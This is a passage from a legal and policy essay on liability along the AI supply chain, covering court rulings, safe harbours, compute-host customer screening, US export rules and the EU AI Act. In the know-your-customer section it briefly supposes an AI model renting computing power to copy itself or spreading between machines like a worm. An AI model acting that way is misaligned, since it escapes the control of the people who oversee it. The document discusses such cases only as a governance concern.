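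According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a surveillance system called the Golden Shield to find Falun Gong members, and Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco allegedly campaigned for the contract and handed out brochures at Chinese trade shows that described its products as useful for *douzheng*, the party's term for its violent campaigns against such groups. Its engineers then allegedly designed software that recognised Falun Gong members from their patterns of internet use. The plaintiffs said officials used this information to arrest and torture members.

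If that is true, Cisco both encouraged the persecution and tailored a product to it. On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled for Cisco, but only on the ground that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. It did not decide whether such conduct makes a supplier an accomplice.

The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under it, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. With no right to sue over the violations themselves, the plaintiffs could not sue anyone for helping to commit them. One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. Eight justices held that this act does not cover people who only help a torturer.

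The three dissenters on the 1789 statute thought the worry about foreign policy was overstated. Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. China was not a party to the case and had not objected to it. Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids aiding and abetting these abuses.

*U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, says that only claims about piracy, the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct (a government's promise of safe passage) survive under the statute. The firm adds that settlements, which had often been the main way such plaintiffs got paid, may shrink. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* describes much the same effect in a more dismayed tone.

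Cox won because it had not intended the wrongdoing, but Cisco won despite the plaintiffs' allegation that it had. The Cisco ruling therefore does little to support the moral case for immunity, though it gives suppliers considerable protection in practice.

### The safe harbours

Legislators have also written immunity into statutes. The best-known example is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. A court had recently treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Section 230 removed that penalty for moderating. It bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

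The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 has separate rules for transmission, caching and hosting. Caching means keeping temporary copies close to users so that pages load faster.

| Safe harbour | What it protects | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Online services, for information that others provide | The service did not help create the information |
| DMCA (US) | Internet providers and online platforms, for users' copyright infringement | Terminate repeat infringers; platforms that store material also remove it after notice |
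| DSA, transmission | Carriers, for information they pass on | Do not start the transmission, choose its recipient, or select or change the information |
| DSA, caching | Companies that keep temporary copies | Do not change the information; remove the copy promptly on learning that the original is gone |
| DSA, hosting | Companies that store information at a customer's request | Do not know that it is illegal, or remove it promptly on finding out |

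Section 230 gives the strongest protection, since a service keeps it even if it ignores complaints. It has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and some sex trafficking claims. Cox could not rely on it because of the intellectual property exception.

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes stricter conditions on firms that have more control over the information. A carrier keeps its protection from liability even if it knows that a customer is sending something illegal, while a host with the same knowledge must act to keep its protection. Governments may not impose a general duty on any of these firms to monitor what they carry or store, but courts can order a firm to stop a particular infringement. A host that loses its protection is liable only if the claimant shows that the host broke some other law.

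Legislators wrote these rules for text, pictures and files, and the rules fit AI infrastructure imperfectly. A host that stores the triage assistant's program is storing information at the integrator's request, but the advice about jaw pain did not exist until the host's chips computed it. It is less clear that a safe harbour for stored information covers harm that arises from computation.

### Who is the author of an AI's answer?

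A ruling of 28 May 2026 by the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), shows how a company can lose a host's protection by supplying the AI itself. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When someone typed in a Munich publisher's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "yes". It accused the publisher and a related company of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and falsely linked them to disreputable firms. Its leading source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither company.

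Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically. If so, the German rule for ordinary search results would apply, and Google would not have to act until someone told it about an obvious violation.

The court disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement. Google's AI had evaluated the results in its own words, arranged them in its own way and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the algorithms. It could also have checked the overview against the linked pages, whereas a search engine can't investigate every website it lists. The court added that people need search results to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries.

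If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had no remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. The court also rejected the argument that readers could check the links themselves, since a false statement can do harm even if a careful reader could disprove it.

Google therefore could not use the DSA's safe harbour for hosts. The court ordered it to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Giovanni Vetrugno (2026) finds the error ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google said it would appeal, Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

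The ruling may not settle the question even within Germany. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that a Berlin court decided another case about AI search only days later. The law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich judgment with another German decision and found that the two courts took different approaches. It concludes more generally that once a court treats an AI's output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text.

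The Munich reasoning would not make every host an author. If Google had rented its computers from another company, that company would have remained a host, because it would not have offered the overviews to the public or controlled how they worked. In the hospital example, those most likely to count as authors of the triage advice are the hospital, which offers the assistant to patients, and the integrator, which shaped its answers.

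A cloud host that sells access to a model per call is harder to classify. It runs the model that produces the answer, and if it also trained the model, it has much of the control that counted against Google. But it does not present the answer to the patient as its own.

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided, and it counts anyone responsible for creating information, even in part, as a provider of it. A company whose own model wrote a false accusation would therefore find it hard to argue that the accusation came from someone else, while a firm that only rented out the computers that ran the model could argue this much more easily.

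### California's 30-day rule

Legislators can withdraw immunity for a particular kind of harm, as California has for deepfake pornography. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) covers companies that help keep a "deepfake pornography service" running, which it defines as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create realistic fake images of people naked or having sex. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*.

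Suppose a student discovers that an app has made and published fake nude pictures of her, and that the app runs on chips rented from a cloud host. On 1 March she writes to the host's complaints address, naming the app, describing what the host supplies to it, and including her contact details and evidence. The host has 30 days to take all necessary steps to stop supplying the app. If it still supplies the app after 31 March, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse.

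The student could then claim her actual losses, or choose a sum between $1,500 and $50,000 for each work, or up to $250,000 if the host acted with malice. She could also seek punitive damages. A public prosecutor could sue for $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone was harmed.

This is close to the rule the Supreme Court refused to create in Cox, where continuing to serve a known wrongdoer was not enough for liability. Justice Thomas had pointed out that Congress normally says so when it wants secondary liability. California's legislature expressly imposed it for one kind of abuse.

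It also allowed only the person in the pictures or a public prosecutor to start the 30 days, so a company like MarkMonitor could not do it with automated notices. General image generators fall outside the definition even if some people misuse them in the same way. A court can extend the deadline to protect a police investigation. But a host must judge for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, and the law has no penalty for cutting off the wrong customer, so a host that is in doubt has good reason to close the account.

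The law also exempts internet providers from liability for merely transmitting material or giving access to it, and it does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects. The Section 230 exemption could be a large gap. A company that stores the app's finished pictures might argue that it is only hosting someone else's information. That argument looks weaker for a company that rents out the chips used to generate the pictures, though courts would have to decide.

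### Three hosts

A host that ignores complaints is in a similar position to Cox, or a worse one. Suppose its customer clones people's voices to trick their grandparents into sending money, and victims have complained to the host and given the account's details. If the complaint were about copyright, the Cox ruling would protect the host. For fraud, an American court would probably ask whether the host was only indifferent or knew about this customer and kept serving it. In the EU, a sufficiently precise notice counts as knowledge, so the host would lose its safe harbour unless it acted promptly. California's 30-day rule would not apply, because it covers only deepfake pornography.

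Another host builds a custom computer cluster for a foreign security service, which uses it to choose people to arrest for their religion. The host's engineers adapt the software to recognise worshippers. It is hard to call the host indifferent, because it gives this customer the kind of special treatment that was missing in *Taamneh*.

However, building something to order is not necessarily tailoring in the sense used in Cox. The chips could be used just as well for weather forecasting, so the host's lawyer would point to their lawful uses. The software that picks out worshippers would be much harder to defend. Even so, after the Cisco ruling the foreign victims would probably have no claim under the Alien Tort Statute. They may have less chance of suing in an American court than the victims of the other two hosts, even though this host did the most to cause the harm.

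The last host advertises "no questions asked". The slogan alone probably isn't inducement, because it also appeals to journalists, political dissidents and companies that want less paperwork. A court would look for signs that the host specifically wanted unlawful business. In *Grokster*, the evidence included advertising aimed at users of Napster, an earlier service for copying music, a refusal to filter out illegal files, and income that grew with heavy use. If the host advertised its slogan on a forum for fraudsters, or promised to throw complaints away, that would be the kind of evidence Sony never had against Cox.

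## The view that compute hosts should screen customers and report them

Training one of the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which most developers rent. Some researchers and companies therefore want governments to use the compute hosts that own the chips as a checkpoint. A host would identify its largest customers, report some of them to the authorities and stop serving those who break the rules.

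*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks for this purpose, and Heim and colleagues added further duties in 2024. Both papers deal with frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. The hospital's triage assistant uses far too little computing to fall under either proposal.

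### Why the duty would fall on hosts

The computing used to train AI models grew 55 million-fold between 2010 and 2023, according to Egan and Heim, and chips did not become cheaper nearly as fast. Few developers can afford data centres large enough to train the most powerful models, and few hosts can rent out that much computing at once. A government that wants to know who is training these models can therefore learn a lot from a few companies.

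Without reports from compute hosts, governments depend largely on what AI developers report about themselves, and developers have growing reasons to obscure that information. A host's billing records give officials a second source.

Renting also leaves the owner in control of the chips. A rented chip stays in the host's building, where the host can measure the customer's use and end it on any day, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip or control how the buyer uses it. For this reason, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They expected American clouds to lose business under a ban while China built its own industry or rented elsewhere. They preferred monitoring such customers and refusing large amounts of computing to companies on the Entity List, the US government's register of restricted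 foreign parties.

The argument that hosts give officials a second source of information about developers is weaker when the developer owns the data centre. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties there too, so that a company could not escape them by calling its training internal. But SpaceX would then be reporting on itself when it trained Grok on its own machines, and on another company only when it rented them to Anthropic. Officials would have to audit the reports on its own training much more closely.

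### The four functions

Heim and colleagues compare hosts with airlines, which governments already use to enforce security rules. Each of the four functions they propose for hosts has a rough equivalent at the airport.

| Function | What an airline does | What a compute host would do |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Maintains a security plan | Protects models and data from theft, and AI services from attack |
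| Record keeper | Keeps records on passengers | Keeps high-level records of who used how much computing |
| Verifier | Checks passengers' identities | Confirms who the customer is and whether its reports are accurate |
| Enforcer | Refuses boarding after specified violations | Limits or refuses computing to customers who break the rules |

Suppose a start-up rents 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to train a model. As securer, the host guards the building and the network so that nobody can copy the finished model. A thief who copied it would get the model without paying to train it, and could strip out its safeguards. If dozens of essential services later depended on the model, the host would also have to protect it from an attack that could shut them all down at once.

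As record keeper, the host would note that the start-up used 43.2 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have carried out at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are slower, and at 40% of top speed the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵. The US government's reporting threshold in 2023 was 10²⁶, which lies between the two figures, so the host could not tell from the bill alone whether the start-up had crossed it. The host would also need a record of how close to top speed the chips had run.

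As verifier, the host would confirm that the start-up was a real company and compare its total compute use with what it had told the government. The host could also check for a licence if the law required one. It could not tell from its ordinary records which data the start-up had used or whether the start-up had run a particular safety test.

A host acting as enforcer could refuse to rent chips to an unlicensed start-up. Heim and colleagues also imagine a host disabling an AI system that had begun to spread from machine to machine like a computer worm.

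They treat reporting to the government as a separate matter for laws to define. Egan and Heim propose a scheme, led by the Commerce Department, in which hosts would report customers who match "high-risk" profiles that the government draws up. It would apply only above a threshold of total computing operations, which officials would revise as training methods and society changed.

### The comparison with banks

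Banks' money-laundering checks are the closest precedent, and they continue after the account is open. When an import company opens an account, the bank finds out who owns it and what it trades in. If the company then receives large sums from strangers, the bank asks why, and may have to report the payments or stop them.

A compute host could screen and report customers as a bank does, but it would have less information for judging whether a customer is suspicious. A bank sees the amount of every payment and the names on both sides. A host sees that a customer has started a very large training run, which looks much the same whether the model will design antibiotics or toxins. The host can therefore establish who a customer is much better than it can tell what the customer is doing.

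Compute hosts have another advantage over banks. Banks screen everyone who opens an account, but a scheme for frontier AI would apply only to a small number of very large customers, so a host could have a person examine each one.

Identity checks might also stop an AI model from renting computers for itself. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that a model could seek out extra computing power to copy itself. A host that served only verified legal entities would turn the model away, unless a person or company agreed to rent on its behalf.

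### The first American attempts

Following President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues thought the government should extend the record-keeping to American customers who used computing at frontier scale, because dangerous models could also be developed in the United States.

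President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks were also based on an order from Trump's first term, so the proposal did not automatically lapse. But the department had not finalised the proposal when Ramzanali called for it in September 2025.

Export law offered another route, but it had a large gap for rented chips. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026. But the same company could rent the chips freely, because BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS confirmed this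 in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley that also describes the 2009 advice.

Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes Nscale, a British compute host with a data centre in Norway and a customer in Singapore called Spring. Spring was a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. When Nscale applied to sell shares in the United States, its filings did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A host that checked only Spring's name and address would have found a genuine company in Singapore.

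In January 2026 the US government imposed a screening duty on some chip buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell certain chips to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the change covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. President Trump had announced that the government would take a 25% fee.

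One condition in the text published in the Federal Register is that the final recipient of the chips must run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. For example, a data-centre owner in Shanghai that buys H200 chips must stop a prohibited military institute from logging in. American officials will struggle to check whether the owner is doing this, and they cannot take the chips back if it is not.

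Members of Congress wanted a more direct power. The Remote Access Security Act, in the form the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as well as their export. The older controls apply to the movement of goods. A power over access could also cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, even though no chip crosses a border.

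### The export rule of November 2026

The rule now in force relies on the older power over goods. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

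The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers customers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Neither Spring's address in Singapore nor Nscale's choice of Norway would exempt Spring from the rule.

Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give such a company significant computing power, directly or indirectly. Under export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts. Chip exporters and data centres must also investigate their customers, including indirect owners.

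This is very different from the copyright rule in *Cox*, which let an internet provider keep serving subscribers it knew were pirating. A host that rents to Spring without asking who owns it cannot safely rely on its ignorance.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. The 2,000 B200s that ByteDance had access to in Norway would total about six times the threshold.

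A host cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one system between sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. Suppose a host gives a Chinese-owned customer 500 H100s in Oslo and 500 in Stockholm. Each site's TPP is 7.9 million, which is below the limit. If the two sites work as one system, their combined TPP is 15.8 million and the host needs a licence.

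The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips. A Portuguese host might buy 1,000 H100s to serve European drug companies, and this rule requires no licence for that use. If the host later wants to rent 800 of them to Spring, it must first get a licence, even though the chips have been in Portugal for a year. It would still need the licence if the chips were built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

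Hosts that were already providing this much computing to such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier such arrangements "contestable", so some hosts may also have to defend what they did before the rule existed.

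BIS reviews licence applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for an online shop. ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips to choose TikTok videos, but its host would need a licence if ByteDance used them to train a language model. The host has to find out how the customer uses the chips, which is harder than finding out who owns the customer.

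### How the rule compares with the proposals

The export rule includes the identity checks that Egan and Heim wanted, but BIS counts how much computing power a customer can use at once, whereas the two had proposed counting total operations over time. At top speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to customers who are far from training a frontier model.

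BIS set the lower limit because it is also concerned with customers who run advanced models for military or intelligence work, which takes less computing than training them. As chips improve, the threshold will cover smaller groups of them unless BIS raises it. Egan and Heim wanted regular revisions partly to avoid burdening customers who pose little risk.

Under the two rules of 2026, BIS now considers sales of H200s to China case by case, and applies the same standard to renting them to a Chinese company from a data centre in Norway. On Egan and Heim's reasoning, though, renting should be treated more leniently, because the host can cut off a tenant that turns out to work for the military.

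The export rule mainly concerns who owns the customer, whereas Heim and colleagues also wanted to know about dangerous development within the United States. The rule would not affect a reckless American start-up with 20,000 chips and no foreign owners. The United States has adopted the part of their proposal that deals with China, but not most of the part about safety.

### Microsoft's plan

Microsoft has supported know-your-customer checks for AI since 2023, and on 8 December 2026 it asked Congress to require them by law. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that companies at several points in the supply chain check customers who obtain frontier-scale computing and those who get "elevated access to high-risk capabilities", however little computing they use. For example, a security firm that wanted a model with its safeguards against hacking switched off would have to prove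 its identity even if it needed only a few chips.

Adding the second group is important because a compute threshold misses a customer who does something dangerous with a model someone else has already trained.

Providers would keep checking after a customer signed up, looking for signs that someone had taken over the account, was evading the rules or was seriously misusing the service. For example, if an unknown user abroad suddenly used a university's account to run 20 times its normal amount of computing, the host might call the university to find out whether someone had stolen its password.

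Microsoft wants governments to agree on a common baseline for screening customers. It would define what triggers closer scrutiny of a customer and set minimum standards for verifying customers and their true owners, monitoring them, keeping records and sharing information securely. Without a common baseline, a customer turned away by hosts in one country could look for a country with weaker checks. Separately, companies would have to report certain critical incidents to the authorities.

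Besides identity checks, the plan calls for governments to test the most advanced models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wants an agency with legal authority over AI safety, like the authority the Food and Drug Administration has over medicines. In September, six leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary standards, which President Trump called "morally binding".

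Smith would also bar private companies from building AI to break encryption or letting AI improve itself with unlimited computing and no meaningful human oversight, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. Smith suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the very largest computing systems might belong in a national laboratory instead of at Microsoft, AWS or Anthropic.

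The testing would apply only at the "true frontier", and Microsoft would exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, likewise describes exemptions for open-weight and smaller models, alongside customer checks by clouds that sell frontier-scale computing. Those checks depend on how much computing a customer rents, so a developer that rented an enormous cluster to train an open-weight model would presumably still have to identify itself.

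Someone who downloads the finished model and runs it on a few chips would probably escape the checks. Microsoft accepts that powerful capabilities will spread beyond the frontier, and wants governments and companies to use the time before then to repair vulnerable software and strengthen critical infrastructure. That is sensible, but it means accepting that customer checks can only delay some kinds of misuse.

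### Privacy

A customer might reasonably object to a cloud company that watches its work and informs the government. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would mostly use information that hosts already hold, and would apply only to very large users. It would not cover someone who rents one chip to edit photographs. The main secrets at risk would be commercial, such as the size of a developer's next model.

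This is a good answer for identity checks and total compute use, but a customer who lets a host count chip-hours for billing has not agreed to let a government see the count. Foreign governments have a particular reason to object. A French ministry that trained a model on an American cloud, for example, might not want the US government to know. Heim and colleagues recognise this problem and hope that international cooperation and industry privacy standards will build trust.

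More detailed verification would be much more intrusive. With present methods, a host could confirm what data a customer used only by looking at it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to protect data even from the host, could one day let a customer prove one fact about a training run without revealing the rest. Until that works, a law that limited hosts to checking identities and counting operations would avoid most of the intrusion.

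The promise to leave small users alone also depends on the threshold staying high. If better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, officials would have to cut the threshold to a tenth of its level to keep covering that model. Many more ordinary businesses and universities would then fall within the scheme.

### The burden on small hosts

Compliance costs weigh more on small companies. Suppose a proper screening team costs $2 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a host with $40 million in sales, but 0.005% for one with $40 billion.

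Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have a limited effect on competition, because the measures would apply only to hosts that can support large AI systems and to customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is plausible for their proposal, but the export rule has a lower threshold. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $20 million a year, and a fairly modest host could have a customer of that size.

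Losing a customer may cost a small host far more than checking it. Nscale earned almost three-quarters of its 2025 revenue from Spring, while a giant cloud could drop a customer of the same size with little effect on its revenue. Small hosts therefore have less money for investigations and a stronger reason to hope they find nothing. Exempting them would remove the checks where they may be needed most. The government could help them better by providing a shared service for looking up company ownership, so that each small host would not have to investigate Spring on its own.

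### Would the largest clouds benefit?

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses Microsoft of double standards and writes that its push for rules looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals".

Parts of the plan make this charge less convincing. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would probably not exempt open-weight and smaller models from testing, or suggest that the largest computers should belong to a national laboratory rather than to itself. Still, Microsoft already has lawyers, compliance staff and long experience with governments, so it would find almost any version of these rules easier to follow than a new competitor would.

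The export rule gives American companies a more definite advantage. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one and wait. BIS may have good reason to trust American companies more, but the exemption gives them an advantage even over trustworthy Malaysian hosts.

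Screening could also give large cloud hosts useful information about rivals that are also their customers. If hosts had to examine a developer's owners, plans and computing use, they would learn when a competitor was preparing a big new model. Egan and Heim also propose that hosts work together so that a customer could not hide a large project by dividing it among several of them. They ask the government to explain how hosts can share information without breaking competition law.

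Lawmakers could reduce this risk without giving up the checks. Hosts could send their records to the government to be combined, so that no host learns about another's customers. The law could also bar a host's screening staff from sharing what they learn with its sales and AI teams, much as banks keep clients' confidential information from their own traders.

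## The view that responsibility should follow control along the supply chain

Some legal scholars, and to a large extent the European Union's legislators, would give each firm in the supply chain duties that match what it can change. A cloud host would answer for the security of its machines, a model maker for faults in its model, and an integrator for the product it assembled from other companies' parts. A firm could still be responsible when someone else made the final mistake, but it would not have to police everyone downstream. In the hospital example, the woman's family would look first to the integrator, because it decided whether a nurse would check the assistant's advice.

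### Why no firm sees the whole chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) objected in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that most work on accountability focused on single organisations. Software now often consists of services that several companies run for one another. A home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that other people own. One company sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works badly for one group of students, every product built on it has the same fault, and the university may find out only when the software starts behaving oddly.

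A firm in such a chain usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step beyond. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". A model maker does not know all the uses its customers will find for the model, and the customers cannot see how the maker trained or tested it. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so often nobody can do one.

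They hold some firms in the chain more responsible than others, because some largely determine the outcome while others supply support that makes no real difference to it. They say regulators should find out who does what for whom, and should watch a few companies especially closely, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because so many chains run through them. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that because it is hard to find one culprit, others had already argued for strict liability, where the victim need not prove carelessness.

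*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a more exact test, which would allocate responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and "preventive capacity". Preventive capacity is important because a test based on control alone would reward firms for giving up control. Cloud hosts have good privacy reasons for not reading customers' data, but a host that owed nothing for what it could not see would also have a financial reason to see less. A test of preventive capacity would be based on what the firm could reasonably have done. For instance, an integrator that had never looked at the hospital's conversations might have to explain why it never asked for a sample.

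It is uncertain how far firms can see along real supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the empirical record of who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped, so the idea of an accountability horizon is based more on reasoning and examples than on measurement.

### Three ways to become a provider

Article 25 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed attempt to write this view into law. It concerns high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The provider of such a system has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks and data quality, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is suitably accurate and robust. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements.

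The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which an integrator, a hospital or any other third party takes on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

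A contract can assign the duties differently in the case of rebranding. Article 25 makes no such allowance for the other two.

A modification is substantial if the first conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes would probably be substantial, which would make the retailer a provider.

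Smaller changes are harder to classify. The HR department might only lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor supplied. This changes who gets interviews without changing the code. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate.

The answer depends partly on what the vendor wrote in the original assessment. The retailer can move freely between cut-offs if the vendor foresaw and tested a range of them, but may need a new assessment if the vendor tested only one. Vendors can therefore shift work to their customers by defining the original system narrowly. Schnurr also suggests that regulators might periodically review whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial change, though he accepts that this would cost companies more.

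A system's purpose can change without any technical change to the original system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and connects it to a tool that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company has become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though the chat system works as it did before.

It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in HR uses it to summarise CVs. Treating this as enough would make providers of many ordinary employers, but never doing so would allow a company to avoid the rules by letting its staff improvise what it would otherwise have bought. An AI agent could also start doing recruitment work while pursuing a broader task, without anyone choosing to use it for that. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the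 classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical examples of what counts as high-risk, but they were still a draft when the Commission published them in May.

A different rule applies to an integrator that retrains a general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not settle who is then responsible for the model, and describes a test based on one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the maker used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, an integrator that used more than 10²⁴ to modify the model could become the provider of a new model, with a model maker's duties. Most integrators use far less when they adapt a model to a customer's documents.

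### What the first provider still owes

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the change-of-purpose rule while the Act was still a proposal. They argued that it could make a customer responsible for how someone else had trained and tested a model, even though the customer could neither see nor change that work. The company that controlled the training would owe nothing. Customers who could not verify compliance might pretend they had.

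The final Act partly addresses this criticism. The first provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider. Amendments adopted in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specify that this includes handing over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing and validation.

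The hospital's integrator would need these things. With them, it could learn, for instance, that the original developer had found the system unreliable when symptoms were described vaguely, and it could test the system itself on chest, back and jaw pain before any patient used it.

But a first provider can avoid this duty entirely by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This opt-out is fair to a small company that makes a chatbot for restaurants and doesn't want to support its use in surgery. It is less fair when a large developer forbids high-risk uses in its terms while its sales staff try to sell to hospitals. Schnurr asks whether such a developer should also have to enforce the ban with technical safeguards, a question the Act leaves open.

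The first provider may not know that someone has changed its system's purpose. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require the new provider to tell the first one directly, and a company with many customers may be unable to monitor every use. The duty to cooperate therefore can't help much until the integrator asks for help.

### Component suppliers and hosts

Article 25 also covers firms that supply an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system without becoming its provider. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. This must be enough for the provider to comply with the Act, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. People who publish free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

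The European Parliament's negotiators wanted stronger duties. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that in March 2026 the negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to makers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The amended paragraph does mention AI models, but Article 25 itself sets no penalty.

The rule is hard to apply to long supply chains. A financial-advice agent may use separate agents to analyse data, plan trades and assess risk, each with its own model, and may also call an outside search engine. The integrator may not know who supplies all of these, and the search engine's owner doesn't know that the search engine is now part of a high-risk system. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) recommends that information travel along existing contracts.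 The integrator would ask its direct supplier, which would ask its own supplier, and so on up the chain.

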